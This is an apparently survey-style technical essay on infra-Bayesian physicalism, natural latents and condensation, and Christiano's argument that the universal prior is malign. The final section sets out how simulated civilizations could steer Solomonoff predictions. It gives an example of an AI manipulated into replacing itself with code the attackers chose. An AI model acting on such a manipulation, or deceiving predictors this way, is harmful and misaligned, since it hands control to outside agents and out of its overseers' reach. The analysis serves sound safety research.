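| Link to the agent's observations | Written into each hypothesis | Worked out by the bridge transform |
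| Goal | Reward that the agent observes | Low loss, which depends on the programs the universe runs and their outputs |
| Choice of policy | Highest expected reward | Lowest expected loss in the worst case |

The idea that infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps most directly from AIXI is a prior that favours simple hypotheses. Kosoy told Filan that we could construct one by taking Solomonoff's prior and replacing Turing machines with oracle machines, which can query an oracle for answers they can't compute. The oracle's unpredictable answers would represent Knightian uncertainty. But she and Appel did not define a prior for physicalist hypotheses, and she has described finding the right prior for general intelligence as a big open problem. The claim that physicalism restores the proper use of Occam's razor depends on this missing prior.

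A Cartesian agent might need a great deal of data to learn to be a physicalist. If a physicalist agent cares only about its own experiences, we can rewrite it as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, and M dominates every computable prior. But the constant in that domination depends on the length of a program for the prior, and that program has to include the agent's source code. Highly intelligent agents have long source code, so a Cartesian agent would start with very little weight on the physicalist view. AIXI has no source code to include, because no program computes it.

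Algorithmic information theory uses programs to generate data and measure simplicity. Infra-Bayesian physicalism also gives them a new role, as the one vocabulary that all hypotheses share. Kosoy uses this shared vocabulary to propose an answer to the problem of ontology identification. The agent can value computations, so it doesn't have to look for diamonds among the atoms or quantum fields of a particular hypothesis. We choose a theory of physics in which we can define diamond, and the agent tries to make the universe run simulations of that theory that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel have not extended this method to theories that involve chance.

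The agent then can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it. Filan asked about a quantum universe containing a computer that simulates a classical one, and the reverse. Kosoy agreed that the agent could hardly prefer one to the other. She thinks some people will find this objectionable, and others will find it liberating because it removes the question of whether we live in a simulation. Someone who wants actual diamonds rather than simulated ones will probably object.

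Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence also has a successor. Let L(π) be the worst-case expected loss of policy π under the agent's prior over hypotheses, and let ξ be a second prior, which favours simple policies. The intelligence of an agent with source code G is

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[L(\pi)\le L(G)\big]$$

where L(G) is the loss of the policy that G carries out. An agent scores 20 if only about one in a million policies drawn from ξ would do as well. This goes some way towards meeting the complaint in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that Legg and Hutter's measure depends too heavily on the choice of universal machine. If we change the machine that defines ξ, each policy's probability changes by at most a constant factor, so the score shifts by at most a constant number of bits. Changing the prior over hypotheses is more serious, because it alters the losses and may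 change which policies do better than others.

There is no obvious physicalist version of AIXI with the highest possible score, because the new measure is undefined for an agent without source code. Kosoy expects that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist, since a program can look up its own code and search for a nearly optimal policy, but she and Appel did not prove this.

They also had no theorem about how quickly a physicalist agent learns. Kosoy conjectures that if an agent can learn which universe it is in from an experiment, with almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Without such theorems, the proposed advantages over AIXI, including better resistance to malign priors, rest on informal arguments.

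### The monotonicity principle

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, an agent can never want a program not to run, a strange constraint that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle.

It follows from the bridge transform, which can establish that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. In the example with the rock, α = {0, 1} passes the test, but so does α = {0}. According to Kosoy, this is because any description of the universe may be a coarse version of a finer one. A description in terms of quantum fields, for example, may leave out smaller structures that run further programs. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it must assume that any program it would dislike is running.

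Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. One program is the agent choosing an action after seeing red, and another is the agent choosing after seeing green. The agent likes red and hates green. The middle column below shows the losses we might try to give it, and the last column shows the losses that affect its choices.

| Programs certain to run | Intended loss | Loss in the worst case |
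|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 10 |
| Red only | 0 | 10 |
| Green only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

In every row, the green-room program might also be running, so the agent expects a loss of 10 whatever it does. Because it hates the green room, it has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. Losses influence choices as intended only if running more programs never increases them. Running neither program must therefore be the worst case, and running both must be the best. The agent may still prefer running only the red-room program to running only the green-room program, or the reverse.

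For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an additional copy of itself can never be bad. For an agent that cares about the world, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything, and creating another, disconnected universe can never be bad, however miserable its inhabitants. Most people disagree, since they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Filan gave the example of two programs, one that is a happy man and one that is a person who wishes not to exist. The agent can't want the first to run and the second not to.

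Kosoy and Appel suggested four possible responses, roughly from most to least plausible.

- **Humans are not perfect physicalists.** Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took centuries to stop treating human minds as special. We might then need a theory of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe.
- **The formalism is wrong.** We could keep only the cases in which as few programs as possible run. But a more detailed description of the universe would then no longer be consistent with a coarser one, which Kosoy and Appel expect would damage the agent's ability to learn.
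- **Nobody can be sure what death is like.** An agent that gives some probability to an afterlife might rank death above the worst possible outcome, so preferences that appear to break the rule may really express beliefs.
- **The principle is correct, and we should accept its consequences.**

The response about humans may explain why we break the principle, but it makes the theory less useful for describing what we want. This matters because Kosoy proposes, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an AI based on infra-Bayesian physicalism that would learn its user's values and act on them. If those values include preventing lives that are worse than nothing, the AI can't represent them exactly. The appeal to an afterlife seems weaker still, since someone can think a world of suffering is worse than an empty one without having any view about death.

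Kosoy has argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that follows the closest monotone version of its user's preferences would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but if only those options remain, something has already gone badly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, although it would usually have no reason to. The one exception she gives is an AI that compromises between several users by building a separate world for each, because one user's world might contain terrible things happening to another. Kosoy adds that the argument needs more careful analysis and that she may have overlooked other failures. In a later review she called monotonicity the strongest objection to the formalism and said that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered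 the theory her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world it is part of.

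## Can natural abstractions be stated in terms of program length?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism approaches ontology identification by expressing every hypothesis in terms of program outputs. John Wentworth's research program relies instead on different learners forming the same concepts independently. Its main theorem was first stated in terms of probabilities, and a second version from 2024 replaces probability with Kolmogorov complexity. If that version holds up, Kolmogorov complexity becomes a working tool in a research program that did not start from AIXI.

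### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction, as Wentworth uses the term, is a summary of one part of the world that keeps only the information that matters far away from it. He points out that these summaries are usually far smaller than what they summarize, and that science could hardly work if they weren't. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are such summaries, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

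One reason for doubt is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures, a point popularized by the philosopher W. V. Quine. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replies with evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out the likely meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain recognizable human concepts, and researchers have had some success joining parts of different networks. This evidence is about existing minds, so to draw conclusions about future ones, we need conditions that guarantee agreement.

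### Natural latents in terms of probability

Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a probabilistic model of the same data, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Each model contains a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps explain the data. Alice's latent may look nothing like Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the data, divide the data into the same two parts, and each have a latent that accounts for everything the parts have in common. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

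The answer depends on two conditions.

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. If X₁ and X₂ are rolls of the same loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the other.
- **Redundancy.** Each part of the data determines the latent by itself. In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame is enough to tell the bicycle's colour.

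A natural latent satisfies both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated regions. Either state is enough to determine the temperature, and the two states share no other information.

Their main theorem is that any latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. By redundancy, Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Λ leaves just one possible value of Λ′.

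The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. The conditional entropy H(Λ′|X) is the average number of bits needed to tell Λ′ to someone who already knows X. If X₁ and X₂ have at most ε bits of information in common given Λ, and H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂) are both at most δ, then H(Λ′|Λ) is at most ε + 2δ. This result works with two variables, whereas an earlier theorem of Wentworth's about abstraction applied only to infinitely many, so it had no definite consequence for a finite collection such as all the windows in the world.

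It also answers the question about Alice and Bob. If Alice's latent is natural, it satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation by assumption, so Bob's determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. He could also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy. Natural latents are therefore the only ones that give Alice her guarantee.

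Many datasets have no natural latent. In the exact case, f₁(X₁) must always equal f₂(X₂), so unless the latent is constant, some combinations of X₁ and X₂ must be impossible, such as 10 degrees in one region of the gas and 20 degrees in another. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates between the batches. The median toss, which is the side that came up more often, is nearly redundant. If Carol starts with a uniform prior over the bias, seeing the second batch leaves her with an average of about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

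So the bias nearly determines the median, as the theorem requires, but neither is a natural latent. The bias isn't redundant because a batch gives only an estimate of it. The median doesn't mediate because it shows only that heads were more common, while Carol, after seeing 900 heads in the first batch, expects about 900 in the second.

In a March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires the data to give the same information about the latent after any one part is removed. The bias of a die rolled 1,000 times approximately meets this condition, since one roll hardly changes the estimate. Their guarantee was also weaker, because Alice's latent could contain random noise that Bob's lacked. To prove it, they also had to assume that the two latents are related only through the data.

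### Natural latents in terms of program length

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) begins with a customer in a foreign country who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing of it on the menu, the customer agrees, and the expected drink arrives. Both are Solomonoff inductors, and they agree on what counts as that kind of drink after one or two examples, although many other ways of sorting drinks would fit those examples.

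Kolmogorov complexity can't explain this by itself, because it measures only the length of the shortest program. The explanation has to concern the program's internal structure, in particular which part describes the kind of drink.

Let x₁, …, xₙ be strings that describe individual drinks. We split each description into a common part Λ and an individual part φᵢ, so that the universal machine U, given Λ and φᵢ, prints xᵢ. Mediation now means that the common part and all the individual parts together are within ε bits of the shortest possible:

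$$\ell(\Lambda,\phi_1,\ldots,\phi_n)\le \epsilon+\min\{\ell(\lambda,f_1,\ldots,f_n) : U(\lambda,f_i)=x_i \text{ for all } i\}$$

Redundancy means that the common part and one individual part are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that one drink:

$$\ell(\Lambda',\phi'_i)\le \epsilon'+\min\{\ell(\lambda,f) : U(\lambda,f)=x_i\}\quad\text{for every } i$$

Suppose the descriptions of two drinks share a 1,000-bit recipe, and each has 300 bits of its own detail, such as the exact shape of the ice. The shortest description of both drinks takes about 1,600 bits. Mediation requires the recipe to be in Λ, because repeating it in φ₁ and φ₂ would bring the total to 2,600. It also allows us to move the first drink's detail into Λ, since the total stays at 1,600.

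Redundancy instead limits what Λ′ can contain. The shortest description of the second drink alone takes 1,300 bits. If Λ′ contained the first drink's detail, describing the second drink using Λ′ would take 1,600 bits, so Λ′ can hold only what both drinks have in common. It may still leave out some of what they share, because we could put half the recipe in Λ′ and the other half in each individual part, and each drink would still take 1,300 bits. A string that satisfies both conditions must therefore contain the whole recipe and nothing else.

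The theorem has the same form as before. Let K(Λ′|Λ) be the length of the shortest program that prints Λ′ when it receives Λ as input, and let K(x) be the complexity of the whole dataset. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

$$K(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le O\big(\epsilon+\epsilon'+\log K(x)\big)$$

The bound includes a logarithm because programs that combine several strings must often include the strings' lengths. For a dataset of a million bits the logarithm is about 20, but the O notation omits a constant factor. If that factor were 10, the logarithmic term alone would allow 200 bits of disagreement. That is small compared with a 1,000-bit recipe, but it would make the theorem useless for a 100-bit one. The result is informative only when the data points are large and rich.

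### How the proof works

The proof adapts Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. If a diagram fits a probability distribution, the joint probability is a product with one factor for each variable given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of code lengths, and the adaptation replaces each code length with a Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the diagram x₁ ← Λ → x₂ holds to within ε bits if

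$$K(\Lambda)+K(x_1\mid\Lambda)+K(x_2\mid\Lambda)-K(\Lambda,x_1,x_2)\le\epsilon$$

In other words, describing Λ and then each data point separately, given Λ, takes almost no more bits than describing all three strings together. If the same string appears on both sides, as in Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, the inequality reduces to K(Λ′|Λ) being small. The proof derives this diagram in three steps.

1. Mediation gives the diagram x₁ ← Λ → x₂. Since the whole description is nearly as short as possible, there is no slack in Λ or in the individual parts. Each φᵢ is about as long as the shortest description of xᵢ given Λ.
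2. Redundancy implies that a short program can compute Λ′ from any one data point. Let p be a program for xᵢ that is within ε′ bits of the shortest. Describing p and xᵢ together takes about ℓ(p) bits, since p produces xᵢ. It also takes about K(xᵢ) + K(p|xᵢ) bits, by describing xᵢ first. Comparing the two gives K(p|xᵢ) ≤ ε′, up to a logarithmic term. The pair (Λ′, φ′ᵢ) is a program of this kind, and Λ′ is part of it.
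3. We can therefore attach a copy of Λ′ to each data point, which gives the chain Λ′ ← x₁ ← Λ → x₂ → Λ′. Rules for moving the starting point of a chain and for deleting strings from it remove x₁ and x₂, at a cost of order log K(x). What remains is Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′.

Informally, x₁ and x₂ share almost nothing apart from Λ, and Λ′ can be derived from either of them, so Λ must contain Λ′.

Diagrams of this kind are less well understood for larger numbers of strings. In *Abstract Markov Random Fields*, Lang, de Mulatier and colleagues (2026) extend related results about entropy to other measures of information. They say that the precise meaning of the higher-order terms, which involve many variables at once, is not yet clear for Kolmogorov complexity.

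A string that satisfies both conditions is an algorithmic natural latent for the data. Every string that satisfies mediation determines the natural latent, which determines every string that satisfies redundancy. If Λ and Λ′ are both natural latents, the theorem applies in both directions, so K(Λ|Λ′) and K(Λ′|Λ) are both small. The two latents are isomorphic in the sense that a short program can translate either one into the other.

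### The customer and the bartender

Suppose first that the bar serves only vodka. The customer and the bartender have both seen the same shots of vodka, x₁ to xₙ, and each has found a natural latent for them, Λ for the customer and Λ′ for the bartender. By the isomorphism result, each can compute the other's latent with a short program. The bartender makes a new drink by running Λ′ on a new random string, which supplies incidental details such as the exact level in the glass. Since Λ is nearly equivalent to Λ′, the customer can describe the new drink almost as briefly as possible with Λ plus some noise, and so would call it a shot of vodka.

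With several kinds of drink, the bartender and the customer also have to sort the drinks in the same way. If the bartender sorted by strength and the customer by colour, the customer might point at a blue drink and get a pink one with the same alcohol content. The proposed solution is for both to look for a particular structure. Suppose there are eight drinks, and one string is a natural latent for drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, another for drinks 3 and 4, and a third for drinks 6 and 8. Suppose also that the groups are independent, meaning that describing them together is no shorter than describing each group separately.

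Only one grouping can have this structure. If we draw a line between any two drinks whose descriptions share information, two drinks must be in the same group exactly when a path of lines connects them. Both inductors therefore arrive at the same three groups and, within each group, at nearly equivalent latents. When the customer points at drink 7, the bartender makes another drink from the latent for drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7.

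Some sorting mistakes don't break the isomorphism, which holds as long as both latents are natural for the same two drinks. The argument for a unique grouping is less robust because it assumes that every pair of drinks clearly does or doesn't have information in common, and it hasn't been extended to borderline cases.

### What the inductors must already share

The example assumes that both inductors see the same drinks and already divide the world into individual drinks. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls this its "most egregious simplification". Much of a category's usefulness comes from deciding where one thing ends and the next begins, and the example supplies those boundaries as input.

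Both inductors also measure program length on the same universal machine. If their machines differed, the theorem would still hold, but with a weaker guarantee, because the length of the program translating between the machines would be added to ε and ε′. The customer and the bartender need only the same strings and the same machine. They don't have to assign the same probability to every possible observation, which Alice and Bob must do.

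The argument also assumes common background knowledge. Wine and beer both come in glasses and contain alcohol, so their full descriptions overlap a lot, and the rule for grouping drinks would put them in one category. To prevent this, the machine can have access to a database of everything the two inductors already know, including facts about glasses and alcohol. Only information that is new relative to the database then counts as common to two drinks. This also explains how a complicated world could contain such simple structures. But the two inductors must have the same database, or at least use only the parts they have in common. The proposed solution is that natural latents organize most of the background knowledge too, so the inductors can agree on that first. Nobody has proved this, and without it the argument explains agreement about drinks by assuming agreement about nearly everything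 else.

Finally, the theorem concerns inductors that both look for a natural latent, but Solomonoff induction doesn't require them to look for one. The universal prior M doesn't appear in the theorem. A Solomonoff inductor predicts by averaging over every program that fits the data, and most of these programs have no separate part that describes a kind of drink. The result uses the standard definition of Kolmogorov complexity, so it clearly passes the first two tests for a shared reference point. But it is a result about short descriptions, and it doesn't show that an ideal predictor uses categories.

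### Kosoy's review

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* and called its mathematical result interesting. She had thought natural latents might be an artifact of treating Bayesian networks as the right way to describe the world. Because they also work with program length, she became more inclined to think them useful for foundational questions about agents. She hadn't seen an algorithmic version of Bayesian networks before, and she wondered whether the results would carry over to efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity that she had invented but not yet published. Kosoy works on a different research program, and her review expresses interest in the theorem without using it.

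Her main complaint was that the post contains no rigorous example of an algorithmic natural latent and no proof that any exist. She suggested a construction in which Λ is a complicated program that halts on every input, φ₁, …, φₙ are long random strings, and xᵢ is the output of Λ on φᵢ. She guessed that, with high probability, Λ would be a natural latent for the outputs.

As stated, this doesn't always work. Suppose Λ contains a fixed random string w and flips each bit of its input wherever w has a 1. This is the one-time pad of cryptography, and its outputs contain no information about w. Both conditions fail because each xᵢ is as random as φᵢ, so we can describe it without Λ, and including Λ only makes the description longer.

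The construction does work if every output reveals the program. Let Λ print w and then copy its input, so that each xᵢ is w followed by φᵢ. If w has 1,000 bits and each φᵢ has 300, then for almost every choice of these strings, one output takes about 1,300 bits to describe and two together take about 1,600, as with the two drinks above. Λ achieves both totals up to a small overhead, so it is a natural latent. This shows that natural latents exist, but only in a case where the common information is an identical block of text. Descriptions of real bicycles and drinks don't contain such a block, and the difficult question is how often they come close to having one.

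Kosoy also saw a resemblance to sophistication, a concept from algorithmic statistics, the branch of the theory that separates structure from noise in a single string. We can describe a string x by a program that halts on every input, together with the input that makes it print x. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest such program for which the program and input together are about as short as possible. If the program didn't have to halt on every input, a universal program could take the shortest program for x as its input, and every string would have a sophistication near zero.

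A record of 10,000 coin tosses has almost no sophistication, since the program only has to copy its input. But if the dataset consists of two copies of that record, the natural latent is the whole 10,000-bit record. Both concepts split a shortest description into two parts, but the tosses count as noise under sophistication because no simple program predicts them, and as signal under natural latents because they occur twice. Kosoy thought the connection between the two concepts might be worth investigating.

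She found the claim that reasonable agents would form categories this way somewhat compelling, but thought the appeal to background knowledge needed more justification. She also argued that categories depend partly on values, because agents care more about some features than others, and this influences which categories are useful to them. To someone with a nut allergy, for example, the most important fact about a drink may take up only a few bits of its description, so a theory that counts only bits can't reflect that fact's importance. Kosoy suggested that rate-distortion theory, which studies how briefly we can describe something if we accept certain errors, might capture part of this dependence on values.

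### Condensation

Natural latents can't represent information that only some of the data have in common. Suppose a third drink uses the same 1,000-bit recipe, but only the first two drinks have the same garnish, which takes 200 bits to describe. Mediation requires the common part to include the garnish because two drinks have it, while redundancy requires the common part to exclude it because the third doesn't. Each bit of the garnish's description adds one bit to the redundancy error if we put it in the common part, and one bit to the mediation error if we leave it out. The two errors therefore add up to at least about 200 bits, so the three drinks have no natural latent for which both errors are much below 100 bits.

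Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, handles such cases. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk whose clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

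The best arrangement for the three drinks is a recipe notebook with all three tags, a garnish notebook with tags for drinks 1 and 2, and a 300-bit notebook of details for each drink. The table compares the number of bits the clerk carries in this arrangement and in two worse ones.

| Visitor asks about | Separate garnish notebook | Garnish in the recipe notebook | Garnish copied into both detail notebooks |
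|---|---|---|---|
| Drink 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Drink 3 | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,300 |
| Drinks 1 and 2 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| All three | 2,100 | 2,100 | 2,300 |

The first arrangement matches the shortest possible description for every set of questions, which Eisenstat calls perfect condensation. Ordinary compression optimizes only the last row, and Demski points out that the shortest program for a dataset can be unintelligible.

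This description uses program length, but Eisenstat's paper develops the probabilistic version, in which latent variables replace the notebooks and entropy replaces the length of the text. He proves that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must approximately correspond. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result. Any natural latent gives a condensation with one common notebook and one notebook for each part of the data, with at most double the error. In the other direction, a condensation gives a natural latent in a weaker sense, meaning that we can recover the latent even when any one part is missing. The latent is natural in the usual sense only if no smaller groups of parts have extra information in common.

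Perfect condensation is often impossible. One example is two independent coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of the three bits are independent, so no notebook can usefully have more than one tag. Three separate notebooks contain three bits, but any two bits determine the third, so the shortest description of all three takes only two. Demski attributes the impossibility to interaction information, which can be negative, as it is here. He adds that condensation ignores how much computation it takes to get an answer from the notebooks, and that the rule for fetching them is somewhat artificial. If clerks could decide what to fetch, we could compress the answer to each question separately, and no common concepts would appear.

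*Research directions in condensation* (2026) makes the version based on Kolmogorov complexity one of its two central topics. Kosoy's complaint about examples still applies, since the paper calls for less artificial examples of nearly perfect condensation, in terms of either entropy or program length. Its own example has many loaded dice, and each observation records the sum of two rolls. The latents are the biases of the dice, and no single observation matters much because many others give information about the same dice. The colours at different points of a visual scene probably don't have a nearly perfect condensation. A tree and one of its branches are too close in size to separate simply into levels, and most everyday concepts are more like trees and branches than loaded dice.

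Agreement in such cases may be looser. Suppose two agents summarize a random walk, a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step with equal probability, by storing its values at certain steps, but they choose different steps. If the first has stored the value at step 500, and the second those at steps 490 and 510, the second can estimate the first's value to within about two units. Each of the first agent's variables then corresponds roughly to a few of the second's, instead of exactly to one. How far this kind of agreement extends to other data remains an open question.

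Values can also enter condensation through the choice of starting variables. Demski prefers to interpret these variables as questions that interest us, not as raw observations. An agent with a nut allergy would then have a question about nuts and a notebook that other agents have no reason to write. Eisenstat's theorem applies only to agents who start from the same questions, so two agents who care about different things may organize the same world differently.

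## Is the universal prior malign, and do the research programs agree on why?

The universal prior M includes every program as a hypothesis, and some programs may simulate worlds with inhabitants. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such inhabitants could steer the predictions of anyone who relies on M, and that some of them would want to. Researchers call a prior malign if it gives much of its weight at important moments to hypotheses containing agents that want to steer predictions.

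### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops the argument at length. It has six steps.

1. M weights a program by its length and ignores its running time. A program that simulates a universe for $10^{100}$ steps is hardly longer than one that stops after ten.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule.
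3. Such a program must also specify which part of its universe to print, such as the state of one cell at every millionth step. Whoever controls that cell controls the program's output.
4. The inhabitants can discover that their laws of physics are simple. They can infer that M, as used in other universes, gives weight to the program that simulates them, and work out which cells a short program would probably read.
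5. If they care about what happens elsewhere, they can look for a universe where someone is about to make an important decision using M, and simulate the observations that this person feeds into it.
6. They print those observations correctly, so their program keeps its weight. When the decision comes, they print a continuation that will lead the user to do what they want.

For example, if the user wants to know which program to write and run next, the simulators would print one that pursues their own aims in our universe.

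A detour through another universe could be the shortest description of our data. Xu illustrates how with an invented variant of Python in which programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command called exec that runs quoted text as code. A program of 1,000 letters takes 10,000 characters if we write it out directly, but only a little over 1,000 if we type exec with each letter repeated ten times and put the ordinary program in quotation marks.

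Xu argues that the simulators' program can predict correctly and then switch without containing an instruction to switch. It contains only the laws of a universe and a rule for reading it, and the switch follows from what the inhabitants decide to do. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that never switches.

Xu also estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a civilization. In a suitable language, the rules of the Game of Life take a few bytes. He guesses that 8 more would describe a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 more a way of reading the output. The total is about 16 bytes, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000. By comparison, he thinks the observations someone would feed into M before an important decision contain at least a million bytes.

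These figures suggest that a civilization takes few bits to describe, although nobody knows whether a pattern that small could produce one. They don't show that the simulators' program is shorter than the honest hypothesis, which is the program that simulates our own universe and prints what our sensor records. Both programs have to reproduce the same million bytes.

### Comparing the two descriptions

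The argument therefore depends on the difference between two lengths. The cryptographer Wei Dai set out the comparison in a comment that Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes. Wyeth calls the universe in which someone uses M Predictoria, and the universe of the simulators Adversaria. Suppose both have the same laws of physics P but different starting conditions, $I_{\text{Pred}}$ and $I_{\text{Adv}}$. The shortest programs for the two hypotheses then have roughly these lengths:

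$$\text{Real: } K(P)+K(I_{\text{Pred}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the observer})$$

$$\text{Simulated: } K(P)+K(I_{\text{Adv}}\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

The laws of physics appear in both lines and cancel. The second line has no term for the simulators, their computers or their plans, because these develop when the program runs P from Adversaria's starting conditions. If the two sets of starting conditions are about equally complex, the comparison depends only on the pointers.

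Suppose each universe has $10^{24}$ planets, all equally easy to point to. The honest hypothesis then needs about 80 bits to pick out our planet. Now suppose Adversaria's inhabitants have turned all their planets into replicas of the billion worlds where someone is about to use M for an important decision. Then $10^{15}$ planets are replicas of ours, and a pointer to any of them works. Together, these pointers have the weight of a single 30-bit pointer. This 50-bit advantage gives the simulation hypothesis about $10^{15}$ times the weight of the honest one.

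Wei Dai concludes that simulations of Predictoria would greatly outweigh the real one, assuming that civilizations which reach Predictoria's stage fairly often build such simulations. The weight that more simulations can add is limited, because the weights of all the pointers into Adversaria add up to at most 1. If the simulators already control the place that is easiest to point to, a trillion more simulations gain them almost nothing. A commenter on Wyeth's post also denies that running a trillion simulations instead of one would multiply the weight by a trillion.

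Xu reaches a saving of similar size with a different argument. The simulators can ignore every user of M whose universal machine gives the simulators' universe a long description, and Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits them. They can also ignore unimportant decisions, which he estimates at 999 in 1,000. Concentrating on the remaining cases saves them 30 to 40 bits, a saving that people in this debate call the anthropic update.

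*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* describes how simulators with enough computing power could make the selection. They would sample civilizations and identify the inputs to which those civilizations apply Solomonoff induction. They would favour cases where the user's prior gives more weight to the simulators' universe and where a corrupted prediction would be worth more to the simulators.

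Kosoy's version concerns the output channel. A benign hypothesis must specify the bridge rules for one particular camera. The simulators can write the same pixels into something easy to describe in terms of basic physics, such as their equivalent of electron spins. She suggested to Filan that this might make the simulators' hypothesis 100 bits shorter. Each bit doubles the odds, so small differences in length have very large effects.

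| Bits saved by the simulation hypothesis | Odds in its favour | Share left for the honest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | One third |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | About 0.1% |
| 30 | About a billion to 1 | About one billionth |
| 100 | About $1.3\times10^{30}$ to 1 | About $8\times10^{-31}$ |

If the saving were 100 bits, an AI that reasoned this way would be practically certain that it was in a simulation. The 100 bits is an illustration, and nobody has calculated the actual saving.

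### How many wrong predictions the error bound allows

Solomonoff's theorem seems to rule out the attack, since it limits M's total error on any computable source. Suppose the honest hypothesis predicts every bit correctly but starts 100 bits behind the simulators' hypothesis. As long as the simulators copy the real observations, M also predicts correctly. Even if they later stop copying, M's total log-loss is at most about 100 bits, by domination.

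The simulators use up this allowance whenever they deceive the user, because every program that printed the wrong bit drops out of the sum. Making M give the wrong bit a probability just above 1/2 uses just over one bit, so they can do it fewer than 100 times. Making M give the wrong bit a probability of 99.9% uses about 10 bits, so they can do it about ten times. If they use the whole allowance on one prediction, M gives the true bit a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

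A hundred wrong predictions in an infinite future would hardly matter for most purposes, but one can be disastrous if it leads to an irreversible decision. In Kosoy's example, M predicts that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with one whose code the simulators have chosen, and that something wonderful will happen if it does. The AI replaces itself, and the new AI is already running when the next observation refutes the simulation hypothesis. As with AIXI's traps, a bound on the number of errors doesn't limit the harm a single error can do.

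Simulators could do harm even through a system that only makes predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post published by mid-2017, describes people using an inductor to predict what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They read the prediction immediately. If simulators control it, they can insert a manipulative message, and the true answer arrives a year too late.

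The error bound may give no protection to an agent that acts. A hypothesis can predict disaster for any departure from a particular plan. An agent that believes this follows the plan, so it never tests the prediction, and the hypothesis never loses weight. A false promise weakens the simulators' hypothesis more than a false threat does, because the agent notices when a reward fails to arrive.

The threat from these simulations shrinks over time, though slowly. Every simulation that will ever intervene has its weight in M from the start, and these weights have a finite total, so the weight of those that intervene after a given date must shrink to zero as that date moves later. Wei Dai suggested that the simulators could end each simulation after an intervention and start a new one from an untouched copy of Predictoria, so that their combined weight would never fall. Restarting can slow the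 decline but can't prevent it, because the later simulations are already counted in the original total.

Wyeth makes a related argument that short programs can single out only a few moments for the simulators to choose. The roughly one million programs shorter than 20 bits can pick out at most about one in a million of the first trillion steps. Interventions at such moments must become rare, and the user should eventually learn that none is coming. But Wyeth concedes that complexity grows so slowly that the fear of an intervention could affect decisions for many years.

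### Wentworth's argument from large data

In a review of Xu's post, Wentworth draws a more reassuring conclusion from the error bound. If we give a Solomonoff inductor enough data before we rely on it, it will do as well as the best program in any computable world. Agents inside M would then have no influence left, however carefully they chose their targets. He notes that the amount of data needed is unknown because the constant in the bound is uncomputable.

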